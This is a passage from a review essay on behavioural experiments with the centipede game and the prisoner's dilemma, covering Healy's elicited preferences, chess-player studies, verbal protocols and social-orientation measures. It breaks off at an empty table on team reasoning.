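The 43.7% figure probably overstates how many people were clearly generous. Someone indifferent between taking and letting the opponent take counts as an altruist if they would prefer to take at their next turn. At the last move, where there is no next turn, a pass still cost $1 and gave the opponent $6, but only 11% of second movers in the final round strictly preferred to pass, and another 15% were indifferent. Some ties may come from rounding, since the one subject whose answers appear in the slides for *Epistemic Experiments* used only multiples of five. Careless answers probably inflate the figure less. In the winner-take-all game, players labelled altruists passed in only 2 of 12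 cases, so most of those labels may be mistakes, but a similar number of mistakes would account for only a fifth of the altruists in the low-cost game.

Always passing was a dominant plan for the whole low-cost game for 29.6% of students, and 56% of those students announced that plan at the start. About one student in six therefore both had this dominant plan and announced it, still well above McKelvey and Palfrey's estimate of one in twenty.

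### Did selfish players expect kindness?

Healy concludes that selfish players passed because they correctly believed that altruists would pass back. The evidence that they expected passes is good. They may even have underestimated how often others would pass at the early moves, since nobody took at the first three moves in the last round.

The evidence about why players expected passes is weaker. Healy asked each student only for their best guess of the opponent's values, and students tended to guess that the opponent was like them. Selfish players guessed that the opponent was selfish 78% of the time, and altruists guessed altruist 67% of the time. A selfish player might still have thought that a large minority were altruists, but a single best guess doesn't measure this.

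Healy tested indirectly whether first movers at move 5 expected selfish opponents to pass by mistake. If so, those who expected more passing should have been less confident that the opponent's choices fitted the opponent's own values. The correlation was positive (0.41), as was a similar one for second movers at move 4 (0.21). Both are consistent with players believing that some opponents were altruists, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

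Wang found a related pattern when comparing a growing total with a constant one. When the total grew, players were less likely to believe that their opponents were maximising their own earnings. This could mean that they expected some opponents to care about the total, or that they expected more mistakes.

The answers to Healy's questions also bear on one objection to Aumann's argument, which is that a pass would destroy the belief in rationality that backward induction depends on. In the low-cost game, nobody was confident both that the opponent was rational and that the opponent would take, so nobody held the pair of beliefs that a pass would contradict. In the winner-take-all game, a few players were confident of both and then saw a pass. Their belief that the opponent was rational stayed the same or rose, but they were too few to settle the question.

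### Cooperating against one's own ranking

Healy asked the same questions of 150 students who played a prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves. Each player got $10 if both cooperated and $5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $15 and the cooperator $1. About 30% cooperated, close to the 33% in a control group that answered no questions.

Of the 45 cooperators, only 24 made the best choice given their own values and expectations. Another 18 cooperated even though, by their own ranking of the outcomes, defection was better for them whatever the other player did. Healy favors the explanation that they valued cooperating itself as well as the payoffs it produced.

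Noise in players' answers and choices is another possible explanation. Healy's *Online Appendix to Accompany Epistemic Experiments* estimates it using a game in which both players always receive the same amount, so nobody has an obvious reason to report unselfish preferences. About 5% did so anyway, and 3% of choices didn't fit the player's answers. In the prisoner's dilemma, 19% of players with selfish values cooperated, which is too many for a 5% error rate to explain. But the prisoner's dilemma is a harder game, so errors may be more common, and the mismatches went both ways. Of the 37 people whose answers implied that they should cooperate, 13 defected, which a taste for cooperating can't explain.

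The values that students reported also don't fit either of the simplest formulas, linear altruism and inequity aversion. About 20% were conditional cooperators, who preferred to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. With these payoffs, a linear altruist would need a weight above 5/9 for the first preference and below 2/5 for the second, which is impossible. An inequity-averse player with a β above 0.36 would have both preferences. But under Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions, no inequity-averse player would pass in the low-cost centipede game to an opponent who was certain to take.

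Charness and Rabin's formula can fit both results. The player in the earlier example, who gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.4 when ahead and 0.1 when behind, is a conditional cooperator in this prisoner's dilemma and passes at every move of the low-cost centipede game. These weights are only illustrative, because Healy studied the two games with different people.

### What a value for money leaves out

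In 2017 slides for *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy describes two obstacles to the method as insurmountable. One is that asking people questions may change how they play, and playing may change their answers. The control groups, who weren't asked the questions, behaved similarly in most games, but they can't show whether people would have reported the same values if they hadn't been playing.

People may also care about how an outcome came about. A player might be less bothered by ending up with $5 because of their own foolish choice than because the opponent was mean. Healy could ask how players valued the $5, but not how they valued each way of reaching it. To give a player's answer about the value of cooperating real consequences, he would sometimes have to force the player to cooperate, which would change the game for an opponent who knew about it.

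Both obstacles appeared when 64 students played the prisoner's dilemma in turns. Twelve of the 32 first movers cooperated, and eight of their partners cooperated in return. Every second mover who saw a defection defected. Second movers' choices fitted their stated values 93% of the time, but this is weaker support for preferences over payoffs than it looks, because people who had seen a defection reported significantly more selfish values than people who had seen cooperation. Many seem to have waited to see the first move before answering, and it changed how they valued the same sums of money, an effect that reciprocity would produce.

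The centipede experiment couldn't detect such a change, because Healy asked for players' values only at the start of each game. In the last round of the low-cost game, 31% of the second movers who reached the final move passed. That is slightly more than the 26% who had said they preferred to pass or didn't mind, but the samples are too small to tell whether gratitude caused the difference.

Taking turns also removes one reason, unrelated to kindness, that players' choices don't match their own values and expectations. In another game, where almost everyone reported selfish values, 23% of the players in one role made mismatched choices when both players moved at once, compared with 3% when they could see the other player's move first.

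### Can hard arithmetic look like generosity?

Any measure of altruism based on sums of money assumes that people perceive those sums accurately. Witzig (2024), in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, tested this assumption with 300 students in Germany. In each of 240 choices, a student either took an amount for themselves, leaving another person with nothing, or gave that person a different amount and took nothing. Half the students saw each amount as a single number, and the other half saw it as a sum to add up, such as €1.70 + €1.10 for €2.80.

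When choosing between money for themselves and money for another person, students who saw plain amounts chose the money for themselves 45.2% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who had to work out the amounts by addition. On average, the first group was indifferent between €4.74 for themselves and €10 for the other person, and the second group between €5.28 and €10. A researcher who ignored the arithmetic would conclude that the second group had a higher average altruism weight, 0.53 rather than 0.47.

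The students then compared the same numbers with no one else's payoff at stake. They earned money for correctly saying whether one number was more than half of another. Again, having to add made them less likely to choose the number that had been their own payoff (35.1% against 38.8%), which generosity can't explain.

Witzig explains both results with a model in which people combine an imprecise impression of the amounts with a rough expectation of what they usually are. In this experiment, the amount for oneself was usually the smaller one. When the sums were hard to read, people relied more on that expectation and underestimated what they would gain by being selfish. The altruism choices alone couldn't establish this explanation, but the number task supported it. The model also predicts that if people expected the two amounts to be similar, hard-to-read sums would make them look more selfish.

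The distortion is real but small. It could move someone already near a threshold across it, which matters in Healy's low-cost game, where taking and letting the opponent take differ by only $1 for the player. It is much too small to explain why the share of altruists fell from 44% to 9% when passing became more expensive. Witzig's results also support altruism over a dislike of having less than others. When students could take nothing or give the other person money at no cost to themselves, 99% of those who saw plain amounts gave, although this left them with less than the other person.

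### Why Healy and the 16-game study disagree

Iriberri and colleagues, who saw little role for preferences in their 16 games, suggest that Healy found more altruism because he used only games with a growing total, which encourage it. This is partly right, but Healy also ran a four-move game with a constant total of $32, described in his online appendix. Most first movers in that game took at once. Those who passed thought the opponent had a 37% chance of passing next, above the 14% that would make passing worthwhile for a selfish player, but every second mover planned to take.

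A growing total isn't enough by itself to make altruists common, though. The total also grew in Healy's high-cost game, but by only $1 per move, and altruists were rare. His results in that game and the winner-take-all game are close to those of the 16-game study. The two studies conflict mainly over games in which a pass costs the player little and gives the opponent a lot.

The price of a pass doesn't fully explain how willing players are to pass. In a fourth version of Healy's game, a pass cost $1 and gave the opponent $4, so the altruism weight needed was 1/4, almost as high as the 2/7 in the 16-game study's doubling game. Passing was still dominant for more than 40% of Healy's players, whereas only 4% of second movers in the doubling game planned never to take.

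One difference between the games is how far behind a generous player ends up. In Healy's games where passing costs less, the gap is never more than $4, while in the doubling game the opponent gets four times as much as the generous player. The player with weights of 0.4 when ahead and 0.1 when behind passes at the first move of the low-cost game, because taking is worth 10.8 and passing to an opponent who takes is worth 11.4. The same player takes in the doubling game, where taking 40 cents is worth 28 and passing is worth 26.

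The studies also define altruists differently. Healy classifies a player's preference at one point in one game, while the 16-game study assigns each person a single type to account for all their choices. Someone with moderate concern for others would count as an altruist in Healy's low-cost game but would be hard to distinguish from a selfish player in most of the 16 games.

Healy's selfish players would also be hard to recognise there, because they pass early, expecting the opponent to pass, and take later, as many level-k players do. But their stated expectations don't fit level-1 reasoning very well. A level-1 player who expects the opponent to pick a plan at random thinks the chance of the next pass is at least 50% at every move, while the median estimate among Healy's non-altruists was 40%.

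However, those expectations came after two or three games with feedback, while the 16-game study gave players no feedback. People may start with poor guesses and improve them within a few rounds, so both studies could be right about what players expect. Experience matters less in the winner-take-all game, where 68% of first movers took immediately in the first round.

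## Do better reasoners stop earlier?

If people pass in the centipede game because they can't work out the solution, those who are good at backward induction should stop sooner than others, but skill should make little difference if people pass because they care about the other player.

Skill and generosity can be hard to tell apart early in the doubling game, because a skilled selfish player should also pass against anyone with more than a 1-in-7 chance of passing next, which includes the average student. They are easier to tell apart at the last move, as long as the two players won't meet again.

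### Two experiments with chess players

Tournament chess players are used to thinking several moves ahead. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, had them play a six-move doubling game at Spanish tournaments. The first mover could take $4 at once and leave the other player $1, or end up with $256 if neither player took. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, used the same payoffs with 206 players at two tournaments in the United States. The table shows how many first movers took at once. The Spanish breakdown by chess title comes from Causal Methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020).

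| First mover | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |
| International Masters | 22 of 29 | 0 of 12 |
| Other masters | 11 of 15 | 2 of 32 |
| Everyone else | About 61% of 141 | 2 of 42 |
| All | 69% of 211 | 4 of 102 |

The Spanish results appear to strongly support backward induction. Only 7.5% of students took at the first opportunity in the same game. The American chess players, however, behaved much like students.

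Palacios-Huerta and Volij also matched chess players and students in the laboratory, where each person played ten games. When students played each other, about 3% of games ended at the first move. When students knew they were facing chess players, roughly 30% did. Chess players ended the game at the first move less often against students than against each other.

Playing against a chess player doesn't make students better at backward induction, so something else must have changed. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that behaviour depends on players' own rationality and their beliefs about their opponent's, not on altruism. The students' behaviour counts against strong altruism, since anyone with an altruism weight above 2/7 would pass to a chess player too. But Rampal points out that students may have expected chess players to be less generous as well as better at reasoning, and either belief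 would make passing look riskier.

Taking immediately may not even have been the better choice in Spain. Eleven International Masters and Federation Masters passed at the first move. Eight of their opponents took at the next move, which left the first mover with $2. The other three passed, and the first mover then took $16. First movers who passed therefore averaged $5.82, compared with $4 for taking immediately. Eleven games are too few to show that the grandmasters made a mistake, but the choice prescribed by backward induction can earn less than passing.

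### Testing the skill separately

Levitt and colleagues measured skill by having their players also play two "race to 100" games with the same partner, rather than relying on chess titles. In one version, players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because the opponent must leave it between 91 and 99, and the player can then reach 100. The same reasoning works for 80, 70 and so on back to 10, so the second mover can always win. In the other version, players add a number from 1 to 10, and the winning totals are 89, 78, 67 and so on back to 1.

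These games are a purer test of backward induction than the centipede game. One player gets the whole prize, so players gain nothing by cooperating, and the winning strategy works whatever the opponent does. Only someone who cared more about the opponent's money than their own would want to play differently.

Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. Ten of them were first movers in the centipede game, and none took at the first move. Ten players are too few to rule out that a quarter of such people would take at the first move, but the result is hard to reconcile with a rate near 69%.

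Nor was there a steady relationship between skill and stopping later in the game. The 15 perfect players took at about 16% of the moves they reached, and the 87 weakest players, who solved neither race before the final step, took at about 15%. The players in between took at about 30%. (In centipede data from 2025, scores on a test of cognitive reflection didn't predict stopping either.)

The races also show that a chess title is a weak measure of this skill. Grandmasters solved the 1-to-9 version at their first chance 50% of the time, compared with 39% for all players. In the 1-to-10 version, where the winning totals are harder to spot, the figures were 20% and 10%. The chess players in Spain may have stopped because they saw the solution, but their titles don't establish this.

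### Why skilled players kept passing

For most of the game, the American players didn't need to be generous to pass. About 90% of second movers passed at move 2, far above the 1-in-7 threshold at which passing at move 1 starts to earn more on average than taking. First movers who passed at move 1 earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they could have taken.

Seven of the 19 second movers who reached the last move passed. Each took $64 instead of $128, which raised the first mover's payoff from $32 to $256. Two of the seven were among the 15 perfect players in the races. Someone who can plan a route to 100 can presumably see that $128 is more than $64, so concern for the other player, or a wish to repay earlier passes, explains these two players' choices better than poor reasoning does. Some of the other five may have passed by mistake.

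Generosity at the end also affects what a skilled selfish player should do earlier. At move 5, a first mover could take $64. Because seven of 19 opponents passed at the next move, passing was worth about $115 on average. Yet 27 of the 46 first movers who reached move 5 took, a choice that looks selfish but earned less on average than passing would have.

Levitt and colleagues suggest that players saw the centipede game as a game of cooperation. Tournament players sometimes agree to a draw when it suits both, or agree in advance to split their prize money 60–40. One grandmaster explained that he would have stopped against an enemy who would use the money to hurt him. "But this man is my friend," he said. "I can trust him. I will continue."

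Pairs solved the 1-to-10 race with their opening move 20% of the time when they played the races first, but only 6% of the time when they had already played the centipede game. Thinking about cooperation may have made it harder to see that they could solve the race by working backwards, though Levitt and colleagues note that the players may simply have been tired.

A player can see the game as cooperative without caring about the other player's payoff. A selfish player could treat passing as an unwritten deal and expect the opponent to honour it. The grandmaster said both that he trusted his opponent and that he cared what happened to the money. But a selfish player has no reason to keep the deal at the last move, where 12 of the 19 second movers took.

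The American results are therefore strong evidence that people can pass without being poor at backward induction. They don't explain why the Spanish players behaved so differently in the same game. Each group may have had a reasonable idea of how its own opponents would play, but neither experiment measured players' expectations.

### Taking risks against a weak opponent

Part of the disagreement may come from skilled players adjusting to their opponents. Rampal tested this in a game where cooperation isn't possible. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second mover can always win by making each of the first mover's moves and the reply to it add up to four.

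Before playing, each person said whether they wanted to go first or second, and a computer picked one player's choice to implement. Winning paid 500 points for the first mover and 200 for the second, while losing paid 50. Going second guarantees a win for someone who knows the solution. Going first pays more on average only if the opponent has more than a 1-in-3 chance of making a mistake, because at 1 in 3 the average payoff is 200 points.

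Seventy-four students practised for 12 rounds and then played eight more in a pool that included 80 beginners. Everyone knew whether their current opponent had practised. By the end of the practice rounds, almost all the trained players chose to go second against each other and then played perfectly. Against beginners, they chose to go first significantly more often, giving up a sure win in the hope of a larger prize.

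In a second experiment, trained players saw only how their opponent had done in a similar game against a computer. They again took more risks against opponents who had lost. So skilled players can infer weakness from a few moves and act on it without anyone telling them how experienced the opponent is.

A similar motive could lead an expert to pass in a centipede game, giving up a certain gain because the opponent may fail to take at the next move. This fits the finding that chess players stopped less often against students, but the finding doesn't show whether they expected mistakes or kindness from the students.

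### What players say as they decide

Asking players to think aloud can help separate motives that lead to the same choice. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) did this with 12 students and staff at the University of Leicester in *Exploring cooperation and competition in the Centipede game through verbal protocol analysis*. The participants formed six fixed pairs, and each pair played ten rounds of the six-move doubling game. Of the 60 games, 18 reached the end without either player taking, and only one ended at the first move.

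The researchers identified more than 30 motives. The table shows the five that correspond to social value orientations.

| Motive | Participants who voiced it | Number of remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 10 | 33 |
| Both players' total | 7 | 24 |
| Equality | 5 | 19 |
| Doing better than the other player | 3 | 13 |
| The other player's payoff | 3 | 7 |

Most people gave several of these reasons, depending on what had just happened and on the stage of the game. When players passed at the first move, they most often expressed a wish to do something and see what would happen, which the researchers call activity bias. When they passed at the last move, they most often mentioned the joint payoff, but also altruism, habit and the satisfaction of finishing the game.

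These counts are only a rough guide to what drives behaviour. Talkative participants contribute more remarks, and some people said almost 1,500 words while others said fewer than 200. People may also act for reasons they don't mention. Still, the counts suggest that an early pass often requires neither kindness nor much calculation, and that concern for the other player matters more when passing clearly costs money.

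Eight of the 12 participants thought at least one step ahead about their partner's move at some point, but only one worked through the full backward induction. This participant, a second mover, passed at move 6, the last move, in each of the first eight rounds, receiving £6.40 when he could have had £12.80. He explained that if he took at move 6, his partner would start taking at move 5, and cooperation would then unravel in later rounds. He took in rounds 9 and 10, when his partner had little time left to retaliate.

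So the best reasoner in the group passed at the last move partly to protect his own future earnings. At one point he also thought the roles might switch, giving him a chance at the largest prize. Another second mover passed at the last move in all ten rounds but showed no sign of reasoning ahead about his partner's choices. He said things were looking good for both of them, though "a bit better for him than for me." The two pairs' results were almost identical, and an observer who saw only the moves would probably have attributed the same motive to both second movers.

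In the only game that ended at move 1, the first mover was annoyed that his partner kept stopping and wanted to retaliate, so backward induction doesn't explain that game either. The study had only 12 people, who played with fixed partners, so we can't tell from it how common any of these motives is among strangers who meet once. But it does show that we can't infer good reasoning from taking immediately, or kindness from passing at the end.

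### Making the payoffs harder to read

Experimenters can make the same game harder instead of comparing people with different skills. In *Representation effects in the centipede game*, Crosetto and Mantovani (2018) had 210 people in Germany play a twelve-move game. A player who takes at move *t* gets 4*t* euros and the opponent gets *t*. One group saw all the final payoffs on a diagram. A second group got only the formula. A third group saw how each pass would change the two payoffs, so the first pass appeared as a loss of €2 for the player and a gain of €7 for the opponent if the opponent took next.

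Everyone could work out the same final payoffs, so someone who cared only about those payoffs, selfishly or not, had no reason to play differently. Yet games ended at move 3.5 on average with the diagram and at about move 4.1 or 4.2 in the other two groups. The gap persisted over 12 rounds with new partners, although all three groups stopped sooner with experience. With the diagram, games ended at move 4.5 on average in the first round and at move 2.3 in the last.

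The third format also tests reciprocity, because showing each pass as a gift might encourage players to repay it. A similar presentation has increased cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas, but here it had no detectable effect beyond that of the plain formula. Crosetto and Mantovani also found that participants' attitudes to trust and risk didn't account for the difference between the formats. They conclude that people pass for longer when it is harder to see how the game will end.

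That explanation works less well across experiments. Crosetto and Mantovani (2012), in *Availability of Information and Representation Effects in the Centipede Game*, compare their results with an experiment by James Cox and Duncan James in which a similar change made people stop earlier. In Cox and James's game, the player who didn't take got nothing, and the possible gains from waiting were small. Crosetto and Mantovani suggest that in such a competitive game, people respond to extra difficulty by ignoring the future and taking what they can. This is plausible, but it means poor reasoning can shorten a game as well as lengthen it, so a researcher can't infer how well people reason just from how long they keep passing.

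### Changing only how people choose

Hu and colleagues compared the strategy method with direct response, keeping the payoffs and their presentation the same and changing only how players entered their choices. Players chose move by move, wrote out full plans, or picked from a list of four plans that specified only where they would first take. Games ended about a seventh of a move later when players picked from the list than when they chose move by move (p = 0.044) or wrote out full plans (p = 0.025).

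The games included two in which both payoffs rose by equal steps, two in which they doubled and two in which the total stayed constant. Players got no feedback until the move-by-move games, which always came last. To make the comparison fair, the researchers combined the written plans of each pair that met in the move-by-move games.

A preference over final payoffs can't explain this difference by itself. An altruist who passes at every move would also choose "never take" from a list, and an inequity-averse player who wants to take at once would do so under any procedure. Altruists who sometimes make mistakes could behave differently from one procedure to another, but then the mistakes would explain the difference.

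The dynamic cognitive hierarchy, a relative of level-k developed by Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey, does predict the difference. In this model, each player believes that everyone else is at some lower level of reasoning, and revises their estimate of the mix of levels after every move. Players at the lowest level choose at random among the available options, so they tend to pass for longer with the short list.

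One of the constant-sum games shows how this changes a strategic player's choice. With the total scaled to $2, a level-1 second mover, who expects a random opponent, gets $1.20 by taking at move 2. If the second mover passes and the opponent takes at move 3, the second mover gets $0.64. If the opponent also passes, the second mover can take $1.49 at move 4.

An opponent who decides move by move has an even chance of passing at move 3, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 1.49 = $1.06, and the second mover takes. With the short list, three of the opponent's four plans involve passing at move 1, and two of those also involve passing at move 3. Waiting is then worth slightly more than $1.20, so the second mover passes. Real games of this type ended significantly later with the short list than under move-by-move choice (p = 0.005).

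The model correctly predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. Hu and colleagues used a pilot experiment to choose three games that should show a large difference between the short list and move-by-move choice, and three that should show little. The average difference was 0.12 moves in the first three games and 0.17 in the others. Combining the model with quantal response improved its fit.

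The experiment is good evidence that people's choices depend partly on how they expect less strategic opponents to behave. But the difference wasn't significant in either doubling game, including one with the same four-to-one payoffs as McKelvey and Palfrey's. A shift of a seventh of a move also doesn't explain why games get almost as far as move 4 under every procedure.

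## Do people with stronger concern for others cooperate for longer?

Some researchers measure how much people care about others and check whether those who care more cooperate for longer. This can show only a correlation, which is weak evidence that caring causes cooperation. Other researchers avoid that problem by randomly assigning players to treatments that try to change what they care about, such as a reminder, a shared group or a common goal. But a reminder or a group label may also change what players expect of each other.

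### Orientation scores explain only part of behaviour

Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2017), in *Reasons for cooperating in repeated interactions*, tested six reasons for passing. Players might want to finish further ahead of the other player later on, raise the joint total, make the payoffs more equal, exchange favours, or simply keep doing something. Or they might act on a rough impression that stopping pays a little and continuing might pay more. In the experiment, 186 people each played one of four eight-move games 20 times, with either the same partner throughout or a new one each round.

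| Game | Growth in total per move | Taker's lead as the game goes on | Average ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant sum | 0 | Grows | Move 2.82 |
| Constant lead | 10 | Stays the same | Move 4.02 |
| Growing lead | 6 | Grows | Move 4.48 |
| Shrinking lead | 15 | Shrinks | Move 5.80 |

The payoffs had a large effect, accounting for about 31% of the variation left after allowing for the type of pairing (partial η² = 0.31). Keeping the same partner had a much smaller effect (0.04). The shrinking-lead game ended late, which is evidence against the idea that players generally pass because they want to win by more. Pulford and colleagues attribute the late endings to a dislike of inequality, but the total payoff also grew fastest in that game, which gives altruists and selfish players more reason to pass too.

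They conclude that people pass to raise the joint total, because of the rough impression, or for both reasons. The constant-sum game ended earliest, as both explanations predict. But a player can act on the rough impression without caring about anyone else, so this result isn't specific evidence of concern for others.

A second experiment compared 24 people who played move by move with 24 who chose a stopping point in advance. Games ended on average at move 3.40 in the first group and move 3.47 in the second. The researchers took this as evidence against reciprocity and a taste for activity as explanations for cooperation, since both should matter more when people take turns. But with only 12 pairs in each condition, the data are compatible with a difference of almost a full move in either direction.

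After the 20 rounds, participants filled in a nine-item questionnaire that scored how cooperative, individualistic and competitive they were. The researchers correlated each score with how often the person took instead of passing, separately for each game and type of pairing. Only one of the 24 correlations was significant after a correction for the number of tests. More competitive people took more often in the shrinking-lead game with changing partners, presumably because every pass narrowed the lead they could get. This correlation (r = 0.61) leaves 63% of the variation unexplained.

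The eight correlations for cooperative scores ranged from −0.41 to 0.44 and averaged about −0.07, so more cooperative people took only slightly less often. But each correlation came from only 21 to 24 people, too few to detect a moderate relationship reliably.

Pulford and colleagues had found stronger relationships in their 2016 experiments, using the same questionnaire with 114 people. Scores accounted for between 22% and 39% of the variation in how often people took, depending on the condition. Individualistic and competitive scores predicted taking, but cooperative scores did not. When the researchers analysed how long games lasted, cooperative scores were the best predictor. Judging from the test statistic they report, this model, which also included the experimental conditions, explained about 24% of the variation in game length.

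The two analyses differ because counting takes is a poor measure of cooperation. A player who takes at move 7 counts the same as one who takes at move 1. The highest earners in the 2016 experiments passed for a long time but were still the first to take in many games.

### Patience and risk matter too

People may also pass for longer because they are patient or willing to take risks. In *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity*, Keupp, Grüneisen and colleagues (2026) gave 297 people in Britain ten tasks, including a 20-move centipede game against a pre-programmed partner. In that game, 22 people never passed, 63 passed every time and 212 passed some of the time.

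In a test of patience, participants could take a small reward immediately or wait while a larger one grew by a coin a minute. Among the 212 people who neither always passed nor never passed, those who collected more coins tended to pass for longer. In a test of risk-taking, participants earned more by pumping up a balloon but got nothing if it burst. Those who pumped more were more likely to always pass than to never pass. Skill at a planning puzzle didn't predict passing.

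The model explained only about 7.5% of the variation in the centipede game. The balloon result is also ambiguous, since someone might keep pumping because they are keen to earn more, not because they like risk.

Keupp and colleagues found no correlation between passing in the centipede game and their measures of cooperation from a trust game and a game about helping. For the latter two measures, the researchers subtracted what people gave when they could get nothing in return, which removes much of their general generosity. They made no such subtraction in the centipede game, so the lack of correlation doesn't mean that generosity varies randomly from game to game.

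### Generous people may expect more generosity

Even a strong correlation between concern for others and passing could come from players' expectations about their opponents. Suppose a prosocial player in the doubling game thinks the opponent has a 30% chance of passing, and an individualistic player thinks the chance is 10%. If both care only about their own payoffs during the game, each should pass only when that chance is above 1 in 7, so the prosocial player should pass and the individualistic player should take. The consensus effect could produce this difference in expectations.

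Gamba and Regner (2019), in *Preferences-dependent Learning in the Centipede Game*, studied how such expectations can last. A week before the experiment, 256 students completed the slider measure of social value orientation, which classed 139 as prosocial and 117 as individualistic or competitive ("pro-self"). They then played a six-move game 40 times. The payoffs made passing worthwhile for a selfish player if the chance that the opponent would pass next was more than 1 in 3.

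Some students learned only how their own games ended, while others also saw statistics on how everyone in the opposite role had played. Some moved in turn, and others chose in advance where to stop. The table shows passing in the last ten rounds among those who chose in advance.

| Feedback and move | Prosocial players who passed | Pro-self players who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Own games only, move 4 | 68% | 31% |
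| Own games only, move 5 | 54% | 22% |
| Everyone's choices, move 4 | 74% | 87% |
| Everyone's choices, move 5 | 54% | 65% |

When players received feedback only on their own games, most pro-self players took too early to maximize their own earnings. About 38% of second movers were willing to pass at the last move, so a selfish first mover should have passed at move 5. But a first mover who thinks the figure is 25% takes at move 5, never sees what the second mover would have done, and so has no reason to revise that belief. Gamba and Regner call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which people's beliefs fit everything they observe but may be wrong about moves they never reach.

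Public statistics corrected the mistake, and pro-self players then passed at least as often as prosocial ones. Games lasted much longer with public statistics, ending on average at move 5.67 across both methods of choosing, compared with move 4.26 without them.

The students' stated expectations weakly support this account. In the last round without public statistics, prosocial first movers who chose in advance expected more passing than pro-self ones (p = 0.06). Both groups underestimated how much others would pass late in the game, yet many prosocial players passed anyway, so concern for others may also have had a direct effect. The gap disappeared under public statistics, but that doesn't rule out a direct effect, because once everyone knows that passing earns more, both groups have the same reason to pass.

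The last move tests concern for others more directly, because expectations about what the other player will do no longer matter. Among students who moved in turn, those with higher orientation scores were more likely to pass at this move in the first round (p < 0.05), but the evidence was weaker in the last ten rounds (p < 0.1). Among students who chose in advance, orientation scores had no clear relationship with passing at this move in either period.

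Orientation also did not predict earlier moves in the last ten rounds when students moved in turn. Gamba and Regner suggest that gratitude for a pass, or anger after a take, may make the types behave more alike. They proposed this after seeing the results, and the slider measure can't test it because it records only how people divide money.

### Does a reminder reveal a preference?

In their 2016 experiments, Pulford and colleagues tried to influence players' goals directly. They used an eight-move game in which the total doubled after each pass and the player who took got three times as much as the other. The instructions differed only in a one-line reminder. The competitive version said that the players' decisions would determine "who wins". The cooperative version referred to how many points "you both earn", and the individualistic version to how much money "you receive for yourself".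 Players in the neutral condition saw no reminder.

The payoffs determine what a player who fully adopted each of these goals should do. A player who wants the largest total should always pass. Before the last move, a player who cares only about their own money should pass if the opponent has more than a 10% chance of passing next. A player who wants to maximise their lead should pass only if that chance is above 50%, because an opponent who takes next gets a lead twice as large as the one the player gave up.

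| Condition | Average ending, first experiment (60 people) | Average ending, second experiment (114 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Move 4.90 | Move 6.32 |
| Competitive | Move 5.35 | Move 5.98 |
| Cooperative | Move 5.85 | Move 6.30 |
| Individualistic | Not included | Move 6.72 |

The condition accounted for 38% of the variation in the first experiment but only 7% in the second. Players reminded of their own earnings kept passing the longest, which a selfish player might well do to reach the larger sums. Pulford and colleagues conclude that people who get no reminder are closer to competitive, whereas economists usually assume they are individualistic.

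The averages don't establish this. The gap of 0.40 moves between the individualistic and neutral conditions was not significant, and the only significant difference in the second experiment was between the individualistic and competitive conditions. The researchers also point out that cooperation declined over the 20 rounds in the individualistic condition but not in the neutral one, but they didn't test whether the two trends differed. In the first experiment, cooperation declined in the neutral condition too.

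The reminder didn't make people play selfishly either. In the individualistic condition, 18% of games continued past the last move, where the second mover gives up a third of their payoff by passing, and this was the highest rate of any condition. The reminder may have drawn attention to the large sums at the end or changed what players expected of each other, and it didn't order them to pursue a goal. Even if people had followed an explicit order to maximise their own earnings, their play would show how they pursue that goal, but not whether they would have chosen it.

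Other features of the sessions seem to have mattered more than the reminders. In the neutral condition, games ended an average of 1.42 moves later in the second experiment than in the first, a larger difference than between any two conditions within either experiment. Some participants in the first experiment doubted that the prize money was real, so in the second the experimenters showed people wads of banknotes. The first experiment had only six groups of ten, and members of each group saw the same reminder and played each other repeatedly. The analysis treated all 60 people as independent, which probably makes its results look more certain than they are.

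### Playing with a member of one's own group

Earlier experiments found that people are more altruistic towards members of their own group, even when the groups are based on something trivial. Le Coq, Tremewan and Wagner (2013), in *Social Centipedes*, used this to test whether greater concern for the other player makes people pass for longer. They divided 96 students in Konstanz into groups according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and let each group chat. Half the students then played the six-move doubling game with someone from their own group, and half with someone from the other group.

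Social preferences should make games last longer within groups, but games tended to last longer between groups. The most common plan was to pass throughout with a member of the other group, and to take at the third opportunity with a member of one's own. The difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.087), but it raised students' average earnings considerably, from 35 points with their own group to 58 with the other.

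Students expected much the same behaviour from partners in both groups, but they seem to have acted on those expectations more readily with their own group, perhaps because they found people like themselves easier to predict. Le Coq and colleagues modelled the belief each student acted on as a mixture of the stated expectation and an assumption that the partner chooses at random. The estimated weight on the random-choice assumption was 2% for a partner from the same group and 67% for one from the other group.

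Suppose a student says there is a 5% chance that the partner will pass, and the vague assumption is 50%. When the partner is from the student's own group, the working belief is about 6%, so a selfish student takes. When the partner is from the other group, uncertainty alone raises the working belief to about 35%, well above the 1-in-7 threshold, so the same student passes.

The difference between the two weights is imprecisely estimated (0.66, standard error 0.29). The researchers also didn't check whether their own participants cared more about their group, so choosing paintings and chatting may have done little to change preferences. If they did change preferences, the effect on play was too weak to outweigh the effect of uncertainty.

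### Asking "what should we do?"

Players might also cooperate because they think of themselves as a team. A person using team reasoning works out the best plan for the pair and carries out their part of it, whereas an altruist still decides what to do as an individual.

Graf Lambsdorff, Giamattei and colleagues (2018), in *Team reasoning*, tried to encourage this by making a shared goal more obvious. They gave 323 students one of three versions of a four-move doubling game:

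- **Ordinary version.** The first mover could start by taking €8 and leaving €2.
- **Joint-prize version.** Each pass doubled the chance of winning a €200 prize, from 5% at the start to 80% if nobody took. If the pair won, the player who had taken got €160 and the other got €40.
- **Football version.** The odds and prizes were the same as in the joint-prize version, but players passed a ball or shot at goal.

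The average payoffs from each choice were the same in all three versions. Each player could pass up to twice.

| Version | People | Average passes by first movers | Average passes by second movers |
|---|---|---|---|
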